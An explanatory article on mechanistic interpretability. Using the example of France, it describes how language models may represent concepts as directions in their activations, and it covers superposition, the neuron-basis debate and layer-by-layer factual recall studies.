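# How a language model represents a concept such as France as a direction in its activations

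## The model's internal state and what a direction in it is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and the prediction comes from the last list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers encode. Much of their work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents a concept, such as France, as a direction in the space of all the lists it could produce.

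To complete the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model has to carry information about France from the fourth word to the fifth, combine it with the request for a capital, and turn the result into a word.

### From the prompt to the next word

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens in the example are "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is", and many models add a start marker before them. For each token, the model looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers set during training. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this vector to a definition without context. The starting vector for "France" is the same in a question about capitals and in a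 recipe.

From then on the model keeps a running vector at every token position, and each layer adds its own output to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between the layers, since it does no processing of its own. At any depth it is a plain sum:

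state after layer *n* = starting vector + the outputs of layers 1 to *n*

The state, or activation vector, at a token is the value of this sum after a particular layer. Llama-2-7b, an open model released by Meta in 2023 and used in many early experiments, has 32 layers, so the five tokens produce 160 states in addition to the five starting vectors. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove earlier additions in this way.

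A layer begins with a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a query vector from the state at the current token, and a key vector from the state at each position up to and including that token. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head also computes a value vector at each position, which holds the content to copy. It takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the current state. At "is", a head whose query matches the keys of place names would put most of its weight on "France" and copy part of that token's state.

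The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) comes after the heads and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers, called neurons, typically four times as many as the state has entries. A simple function then suppresses the weak ones, and a second matrix converts the result back to the size of the state. Beckmann and Queloz give an idealised example of how this layer can store a fact. One neuron becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the second matrix links that neuron to "in San Francisco", so the layer adds the location to a state that held only the bridge. Real models use many neurons to do this. The same mechanism could add the capital, the continent or the language to the state at "France".

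After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 32,000 in Llama-2-7b). This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and at the last layer the unembedding can decode the next-token prediction directly from it.

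The model makes such a prediction at every position. The state at "The" yields a guess at the second word, and the state at "capital" yields a guess at the third. Only the state at "is", the final token, yields the word that continues the whole prompt, which is why researchers studying factual recall examine it so closely. That state starts out as the vector of a common verb, and attention heads supply all the information about France that it later contains. They move information only forward through the prompt, so it can pass from "France" to "is" but not back.

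The experiments that Beckmann and Queloz review suggest that MLP layers typically recall facts about a subject at the subject token, here "France", and that attention heads at later positions copy the facts from there. Some heads also add facts of their own as they copy. A head in layer 20 can read earlier positions only as they stand at layer 20, so it can't use a fact that first appears at "France" in layer 25.

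### Vectors, lengths and angles

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow from the origin to the point with those coordinates. Its length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers, so a model state with only three numbers, *h* = (2, 1, 2), has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. When only the direction of a vector matters, researchers usually scale it to length 1. The vector *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) already has length 1.

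The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results: *h* · *d* = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, here 2/3, which corresponds to about 48 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means opposite. The projection of *h* onto *d* is the part of *h* that lies along *d*, here 2 × *d* = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting it from *h* leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), which is perpendicular to *d*. Adding 3 × *d* to *h* gives (3.8, 3.4, 2) and raises the dot product with *d* from 2 to 5.

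In Llama-2-7b a state has 4,096 numbers instead of three. Elhage and colleagues give a range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The arithmetic is the same, with 4,096 products to add up, but the cosine between two random directions is usually much smaller. In three dimensions its absolute value is above 0.5 half of the time, while in 4,096 dimensions its typical size is 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 between two vectors in such a model is therefore far larger than expected by chance.

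The individual numbers in the state usually mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect a single number, such as the 1,713th, to represent France. A direction can involve all 4,096 numbers. The state's length matters less than its direction because the model rescales the state to a standard size before each component uses it.

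### The claim and its history

Saying that France is a direction means two things about a model's states. First, we can read France from a state by taking its dot product with a vector, which gives a high value when the text involves France and a low value otherwise. Second, we can write France into a state by adding a vector that makes the model continue as if the text had been about France. Both kinds of vector are called "concept directions".

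Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations whose strength rose in response to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set that strength to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

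The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the word vectors of an earlier type of language model had regular offsets, so that the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matched the step from "king" to "queen". The present formulation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use the word "feature" for any property of the input that a network represents, and in a linear representation each feature has a direction *W*. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the state is

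*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

The network may need a complicated, nonlinear computation to determine how strongly to represent France, but the last step is linear: it adds the France direction, multiplied by that strength, to the activations. Elhage and colleagues argue that this format suits neural networks because most of their computation consists of linear operations, so a later layer can read the information with a single matrix multiplication. They also showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition.

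The term then spread quickly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers that used it in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it, so the count measures popularity more than evidence. Researchers also disagree about whether the hypothesis covers all concepts or only some. Because a concept can be linear in one setting and not in another, Lee and colleagues want every claim that a concept is linear to name the model, the layer, the concept and the set of texts. By that standard, "France is a direction" is incomplete without a qualifier such as "in layer 15 of Llama-2-7b, over prompts about countries".

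If a vector detects France in the model's state, the information is present there, but the model may not rely on it to produce its answer. Finding out whether it does requires an intervention.

### Why the reading and writing directions can differ

The toy networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) used one matrix to write features into the state and its transpose to read them out. The readout is exact only when the feature directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, reading one feature also picks up part of the others, as in the example of the three-number state (2, 1, 2).

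Suppose the model writes France along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "the text is in French" along (1, 0, 0). If the state contains 1.25 units of each, plus 2 units of something unrelated along (0, 0, 1), the sum is (2, 1, 2). Its dot product with the France direction is 2, although the state contains only 1.25 units of France. The extra 0.75 comes from the French-language component, because the two directions overlap. Researchers call this kind of error interference. The vector (0, 1.25, 0) is better for reading how much France the state contains, because its dot product with the state is exactly 1.25, and it gives zero for a state that contains only the French language. Its cosine with the direction used for writing France is 0.8.

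Adding the reading vector to the state, as if it were the writing direction, gives (2, 2.25, 2). This state contains 2.81 units of France and only 0.31 units of the French language. The edit should have inserted France, but it also removed most of the French language from the state.

The transformer's components can also read from one direction in the residual stream and write to a different one, because each component has separate weights for reading information and for adding its result back.

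Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out the distinction between reading and writing vectors mathematically for the last layer. The reading vector for a concept such as male versus female comes from differences between rows of the unembedding, such as the row for "queen" minus the row for "king". Its dot product with the state is proportional to the log-odds of "queen" over "king". The writing vector comes from differences between states, such as those after "She is the monarch of England" and "He is the monarch of England". They proved that a concept's writing vector has a positive dot product with its own reading vector, and a dot product of zero with the reading vector of any concept that can vary independently of it. These conditions, which also apply to the France example, don't require the two vectors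 to be parallel.

Park and colleagues also found a way to reconcile the reading and writing directions. Training constrains only the tokens' scores, so one could double the first number of every last-layer state, halve the first number of every row of the unembedding, and get the same predictions with different cosines. They therefore replaced the ordinary dot product with one that makes independent concepts perpendicular, which they estimated from the covariance of the unembedding's rows. Under this dot product the two directions coincide, and experiments on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters supported the scheme for concepts such as gender and language. Lee and colleagues object that the proofs hold only for the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. The scheme also defines a concept through pairs like "king" and "queen", which does not extend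 naturally to the Golden Gate Bridge, or to France, since no other country is its opposite.

Adding a reading vector to a state is nevertheless common practice. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this a "type mismatch" because a probe, a simple classifier trained on states, is an operation on states and not itself a state. They tested it on the model Gemma-3-4B with a sentence ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", aiming to move probability from "maintain" to "maintains". During the shift, adding the probe vector pushed a good deal of probability onto the unrelated word "to". Their alternative converts the state into the average of the unembedding's rows, weighted by each token's probability, adds the probe vector to that average and converts the result back. This moved probability from one verb form to the other with much less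 going to other words.

How much the two directions differ in practice depends on the method and the concept. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes to recognise states that lead a model to a correct answer when copied into another run. A probe's weights also cancel noise, so they don't necessarily point along the difference between the states that worked and those that failed, and in these probes they did not. For this reason, they calculated the steering vector for each question by taking the average of the states that worked and subtracting half the average of those that failed.

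Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few learned directions, have two vectors for every feature. One detects the feature and the other writes it back. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of 0.57 between them. The match was closer for features that overlapped little with others, much as we would expect from the three-number example. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that the two vectors can carry different information. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many detecting vectors lined up with recognisable groups of input tokens, while almost no writing vectors lined up with output tokens. By the last layer, more than half of the writing vectors lined up with output tokens.

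The best layer for a probe can also differ from the best layer for adding a vector. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared three models that handle several media besides text. Adding a vector worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through the layers, while the best layer for a probe ranged from 29% of the way through to the last layer.

Even so, steering and decoding often succeed or fail together. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector to induce the task and, separately, applying the unembedding to middle layers to look for the answer. Both methods succeeded or both failed in 59 cases. In 10 others the vector worked but the answer was not legible, and in 3 the answer was legible but the vector did not work. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) found that directions good for detecting a concept could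 also steer a model towards it. A single fixed direction per layer could switch a model's output from English to Mandarin. The paper adds that the steering direction cannot always be recovered from the detecting one. With languages, for example, a direction that separates two groups of states may not point from one group to the other.

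## How one vector holds the country, its capital, its location and the next word

By the time the model reaches "is" in "The capital of France is", its state has to carry the country, the request for a capital and a strong preference for "Paris" as the next word. It probably carries some geography too. In Llama-2-7b all of this shares the same 4,096 numbers. If the linear representation hypothesis holds for these concepts, the state is a sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of the concept:

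*h* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + *a*₃*v*₃ + …

Here *h* is the state, each *v* is a concept direction of length 1, and each *a* is a strength. To read France, we take the dot product of the state with the France direction, *v*₁. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so the result is

*v*₁ · *h* = *a*₁ + *a*₂(*v*₁ · *v*₂) + *a*₃(*v*₁ · *v*₃) + …

Because every direction has length 1, each term in brackets is a cosine. If the other directions are all perpendicular to the France direction, these cosines are zero and the reading is exactly *a*₁, however strong the other concepts are.

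### Reading France from a mixed state

Concept directions in real models are rarely exactly perpendicular, least of all for related concepts. Suppose that the state at "is" contains four concepts, with these invented strengths and cosines:

| Concept | Strength | Cosine with France | Contribution to the France reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| "capital of" | 2 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Europe | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
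| "Paris is next" | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The reading for France is 4.4 instead of 3. Most of the error comes from "Paris is next", which is the strongest concept and the one that overlaps most with France. The same overlap could produce a positive reading when France is absent. After "The first name of the heiress Hilton is", a state might contain 4 units of "Paris is next" and no France, and the France reading would still be 1.2.

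Anyone who knew the other three strengths could subtract the extra 1.4. We usually don't know them, but we can read each concept in the same way. If the other three directions are perpendicular to one another, the reading is 2 for "capital of", 1.6 for Europe (its own 1 plus 0.2 × 3 from France) and 4.9 for "Paris is next" (4 plus 0.3 × 3). That makes four readings for four unknown strengths, and the equations have one solution. For France it is

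*a*₁ = (4.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 4.9) / 0.87 = 2.61 / 0.87 = 3

where 0.87 is 1 − 0.2² − 0.3². The same correction fits into a single vector, (*v*₁ − 0.2*v*₃ − 0.3*v*₄) / 0.87, with *v*₃ for Europe and *v*₄ for "Paris is next". Its dot product with the state is 3, and it gives zero for a state that contains only the other concepts. It has a cosine of 0.93 with the direction that writes France. A later component of the model can hold this corrected vector in its weights, so it can take the overlaps into account without an extra step.

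According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026), the cosines in the table depend on the choice of coordinates, but the strengths do not.

A harder problem is that there are many ways to split the same 4,096 numbers into a sum of directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that "cat" and "car" look like real features while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures, yet either pair could describe the same states. Likewise, a single direction for "capital of France" could replace "France" and "capital of". According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the split is unique if each text involves only a few concepts and the texts cover every combination of them. Any other set of directions is then either worse overall or needs at least twice as many concepts for some texts. Real text meets the second condition only roughly,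 since France appears with Europe far more often than with Peru.

The formula also assumes that concepts combine by addition and that a stronger concept means a longer vector. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the first assumption with two trained steering vectors. Each vector made a language model perform one task when added to its state, but their sum made it perform an unrelated task. Later layers can therefore respond to a sum in a way that is not predictable from either vector alone. Hewitt looked for vectors that would behave like this, so the experiment leaves open whether the states a model produces by itself combine by addition.

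### Why thousands of dimensions help

A real state probably contains far more than four concepts. It may also represent that the text is in English, that the sentence is a statement and that the verb is in the present tense. Most of these concepts have nothing to do with France, so we can treat their directions as random relative to the France direction. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosines with it would be about 1/64 in size.

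Suppose fifty such concepts are active, each with strength 1. Each moves the France reading up or down by about 1/64. Because the signs are random, the errors partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of concepts. The total is about √50/64, or 0.11, which is small next to a France strength of 3. If the state had only three numbers, the same fifty concepts would add an error of about 4, which is larger than the France strength.

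If all fifty errors had the same sign, they would not cancel and would add up to 0.78. Errors from random directions almost never all have the same sign, but errors from related concepts can, as those from Europe and "Paris is next" do in the table.

A space of 4,096 dimensions can also hold at most 4,096 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a standard proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* They set each entry of each vector at random to +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. The probability that two such vectors have a cosine above *μ* or below −*μ* is at most 2*e*^(−*dμ*²/2). Adding up this probability over all pairs shows that at least *e*^(*dμ*²/4) vectors can coexist without any pair exceeding the limit.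 For 4,096 dimensions, that is about 28,000 vectors with a limit of 0.1 and about ten billion with a limit of 0.15.

### Superposition

A model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions holds them in superposition, and some interference between them is unavoidable. The corrected vector for France was exact because four directions fit easily into 4,096 dimensions. When there are more directions than dimensions, no set of weights can give every concept a reading vector that is perpendicular to all the other concepts' directions.

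To find out when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. A final step, called a ReLU, replaced negative readings with zero. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposites. This works because when only one feature of a pair is present, the other gets a negative reading, which the ReLU changes to zero. At 90% absence, the network stored all five features in directions that formed a pentagon.

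Rarity matters because of the pentagon's geometry. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while directions two steps apart have a cosine of −0.81. When one feature is present with strength 1, these cosines are the false readings on the other four features, and a modest threshold removes them all. But if two features two steps apart are present together, both at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. A popular account, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, illustrates the problem with a network that mistakes "dog" and "heart" together for "apple".

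Such collisions can happen only when at least two features are present at once. If each of the five is present independently 20% of the time, two or more are present together in about 26% of cases. At 10%, that falls to about 8%, and the benefit of storing a fifth feature can outweigh the occasional error. Like most specific concepts, France is absent from most text, so language should suit this kind of storage.

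In a larger toy experiment with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that the network tended to represent the more frequent features. The lengths of the feature vectors clustered near 1 or 0, so the network mostly either stored a feature or left it out. Changing the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changed how much superposition occurred. By analogy, a language model should be more likely to have a direction for France than for a small French village.

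Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks to compute absolute values while their features were in superposition, so superposition can support some calculation as well as storage. They suggested that real networks approximate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, but called it "very unclear" how far their results generalise to real networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched real language models with probes that could use only a few neurons, and found both neurons dedicated to a single concept and examples of superposition.

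### How many concepts fit

How many concepts a state can hold depends on how a later layer reads it. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that the state is a weighted sum of concept vectors, and the second is that a dot product can recover each weight. They calculate how many dimensions each claim requires if the model stores *m* concepts and at most *k* are active in any text.

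If the state only has to be a sum of concept vectors, and we can read it by any method, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough for *k* active concepts out of *m*. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The method searches all the combinations of strengths that could have produced the state and picks the one with the smallest total, which a dot product cannot do.

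Garg and colleagues prove that about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough to store *m* concepts and read them by dot product when *k* are active at once, and that nearly as many are necessary. The number of stored concepts matters much less than the number active at once. In this formula, doubling the number of active concepts quadruples the dimensions, but the number of stored concepts has to be squared to double the dimensions.

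The upper limit follows from the nearly perpendicular vectors above. If no cosine exceeds *ε*/*k* and no strength exceeds 1, then *k* active concepts can shift a reading by at most *ε*. The proof that one cannot do much better starts from a table of overlaps between every reading vector and every writing vector. The table's rank, the number of independent rows it has, cannot exceed the number of dimensions. A table with ones on the diagonal and very small numbers everywhere else has a high rank, so with too few dimensions some overlaps must be large. Garg and colleagues show that at least one reading vector then overlaps noticeably with 2*k* other concepts. At least *k* of those overlaps have the same sign, so a text that activates these *k* concepts pushes the reading beyond the permitted error. Adding a threshold or a ReLU after the dot product does not raise the capacity much.

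These guarantees cover the worst case, and real models seem to work with far fewer dimensions than they require. With a million stored concepts, fifty active at strength 1 and a permitted error of 0.5, the random construction in the proof needs about 550,000 dimensions to cover every possible set of fifty. Large models have tens of thousands. For a typical set of fifty unrelated concepts, though, the noise in 4,096 dimensions is only 0.11, and only about six of the million readings would be off by more than 0.5. A model can therefore store far more concepts if a few such errors are acceptable.

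The theorem also allows a strange arrangement, constructed by Garg and colleagues, in which the writing vectors all point in almost the same direction as each other, and so do the reading vectors, yet every concept stays readable. Reading France requires France's *reading* vector to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' *writing* vectors. The familiar picture, with one direction per concept and different concepts nearly perpendicular, holds only when all the vectors have a length close to 1.

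### Why researchers say that a concept spreads over many neurons

The residual stream has no preferred axes, but an MLP layer does, because it applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It can lead training to align concepts with individual neurons, so a dedicated France neuron is possible but not guaranteed.

In practice, many neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One possible explanation was superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept uses a combination of neurons and each neuron helps represent several concepts. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two, because polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible cause. For example, two neurons could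 represent just two concepts along the diagonals between the neurons' axes. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own neuron.

By 2023, pessimism about interpreting individual neurons was standard. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* called uninterpretable neurons a serious roadblock and instead analyzed combinations of neurons learned by a sparse autoencoder. Nick Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in Anthropic's small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project he started in the same period found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

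### The challenge of late 2026

In an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. In most recent models a neuron can have a positive or a negative activation, and he assesses each sign, or "pole", separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

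Cammarata explains the apparent mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends to related patterns during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and finally detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic. Cammarata also retrained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated ones.

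This result need not contradict the toy experiments. The five artificial features in the pentagon are unrelated, so a network that runs out of room can only drop them or overlap them. Real concepts can be related, so a small model could instead use one neuron for both France and Belgium. How often large language models do this is an empirical question, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He adds that his percentages depend on what he counts as one job and how many weak activations he includes.

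Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and only rarely to tornadoes.

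Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because a description such as "Colorado" rules out most random passages. In a stricter test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

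The test with the weakest activations shows that few neurons matter at a time, not that each has one meaning. Even the first point depends on how one counts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Goodfire tested, the kept share rises from about 8% to 18% if one includes an always-on expert that Goodfire left untouched. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that the choice of prompts matters, since interpretability research also aims to explain novel behaviour in unexpected situations.

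*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported in January that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparsity was a main reason for preferring those features to neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approached the dispute by looking at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. To translate a neuron's output into words, they used the J-lens, a method that estimates which tokens a vector makes more likely, now or later in the text. Judged by its inputs, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mixes computer security with the Bible, but it adds "John" in both cases. It does so when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt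 asks who wrote the fourth Gospel.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A single activation is therefore rarely ambiguous, though a neuron may still have different meanings in different texts. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Many neurons usually contribute when the model recalls a fact, but most of them represent related concepts.

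### Readable neurons and crowded states

Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. If that vector has a clear meaning, researchers can take the direction that writes a concept straight from the model's weights, without labelled prompts or a trained dictionary. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, these vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Stability across layers also helps, because if every layer used its own code, a France vector written in layer 10 would mean something else by layer 20, and adding up the layers' contributions would make little sense.

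The mixed-state problem remains. Llama-2-7b has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 352,000 in total, which all write into the same 4,096 dimensions. Even if each neuron had only one meaning, their output vectors could not all be perpendicular. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) therefore expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that the need for compression is much greater in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.

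Interference of this kind can also mislead anyone who reads the weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still treats neurons as polysemantic, unlike Linsefors, but its argument about the stream does not depend on this. Even components that each handle a single concept have to communicate through a space with too few dimensions. Two components that never act on the same text can therefore appear strongly connected, because one writes along a direction that overlaps with the one the other reads. Anthropic had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens.

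A readable neuron is also not necessarily a good detector. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen for their meaning usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained probe can combine evidence from many neurons and correct for overlaps, as the adjusted France vector did when it corrected the reading of 4.4 to 3.

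## How the state at the final token is built, layer by layer

Most of what researchers know about how a state like the one at "is" turns into a prediction of "Paris" comes from 2023 and 2024 studies of small open models such as GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia-2.8b. Researchers read states at different layers and also interfered with the model while it ran, by cutting a connection between two tokens, setting a layer's output to zero, or replacing a state with one from another layer or prompt. If the answer changed, the part they had interfered with probably mattered.

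### Collecting facts at the subject token

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the largest GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Each prompt names a subject and a relation, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" examined the subject token's state by applying the unembedding to it and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The paper then measured what share of the 50 appeared in a list of uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's starting vectors, it was only about 4%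 in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so the layers must add most of these associations.

Geva and colleagues then zeroed the output of either the attention heads or the MLP layers at the subject token, across ten consecutive layers. Zeroing the early MLP layers reduced the share of related words at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while zeroing the attention heads reduced it by less than 30%. By analogy, the early MLP layers probably add "Paris", "Europe" and much else to the state at "France".

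The measure counts associations, which need not be facts. For example, GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues connected MLP layers with facts using a method called causal tracing. They corrupted the subject's tokens, then restored one state at a time from an uncorrupted run to see which states brought the answer back. But in 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that they could change a fact by editing weights in layers other than the ones where tracing located it.

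The order of the words may also matter. In "Beats Music is owned by", the state at "Music" cannot depend on "owned", because attention does not reach later tokens. The model therefore has to collect facts about the company there without using the words that specify which one is needed. In "The capital of France is", "capital" comes before "France", so the state at "France" could already favour the capital over other facts.

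### Moving the request and the country to "is"

Geva and colleagues tested in which layers attention heads bring information from "France" to "is" by blocking the final token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. They set the attention scores between the final token's query and those tokens' keys to minus infinity, which the softmax converts to a weight of zero. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer could still reach the final token through the next.

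Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The final token therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject. Geva and colleagues saw the same sequence in prompts with different word orders. The method cannot rule out that some information had already reached the final token below the blocked layers.

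The attention heads that copy information about France to the final token also select the capital, rather than leaving the choice of "Paris" entirely to later layers. Geva and colleagues tested this kind of selection in GPT-2 by applying the unembedding to what each layer's heads added to the final token's state. The top token matched the model's final answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens reduced this to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject token's own state, but first in what the heads added.

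An attention head can extract an attribute of the subject because it multiplies what it copies by its own matrices. A head that attends to "France" could turn the part of the state that encodes the capital into a vector that makes "Paris" more likely, and lose most of the rest. For 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights paired the subject with the answer. These pairings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads contained hundreds of them.

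The heads still depend on what the earlier MLP layers compute. When Geva and colleagues gave the upper heads the subject's states from an early layer, the heads extracted the answer up to 50% less often. Using early-layer states for the other tokens reduced extraction less.

### From the country to its capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied the final token's whole state rather than single additions to it. Their method, early decoding, applies the unembedding to the state after every layer and records the top token. They mainly used GPT-2 Medium, whose 24 layers are numbered here from 0 to 23. The prompt gave one solved example, then a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?", then "A:".

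When the example in the prompt was Somalia, the top tokens at the end of the question about Poland were as follows:

| Layers | Top token |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | Nonsense |
| 14 | "St" |
| 15–18 | "Poland" |
| 19–23 | "Warsaw" |

Merullo and colleagues call the stage where the country rises to the top "argument formation", because the country is the input to a function that returns capitals. They call the abrupt change from country to capital "function application". In the last stage, "saturation", the capital stays on top through the final layer.

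They also tracked the ranks of the country and the capital over many prompts that the models answered correctly. When they plotted one divided by the rank, the country's curve rose and then fell while the capital's climbed, so the two curves formed an X. The same pattern appeared in four sizes of GPT-2, in GPT-J and in BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. The curves crossed about two-thirds of the way through each model's layers, and the pattern tended to be clearer in larger models.

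For several layers, the final token's state can represent the country so strongly that the country's token outranks every other when the state is decoded, although the model never needs to output it. The nonsense decoded from the early layers is harder to interpret, because early decoding assumes that a middle state encodes concepts the same way as the last layer. A concept can therefore be present in the state and not show up in the decoded tokens.

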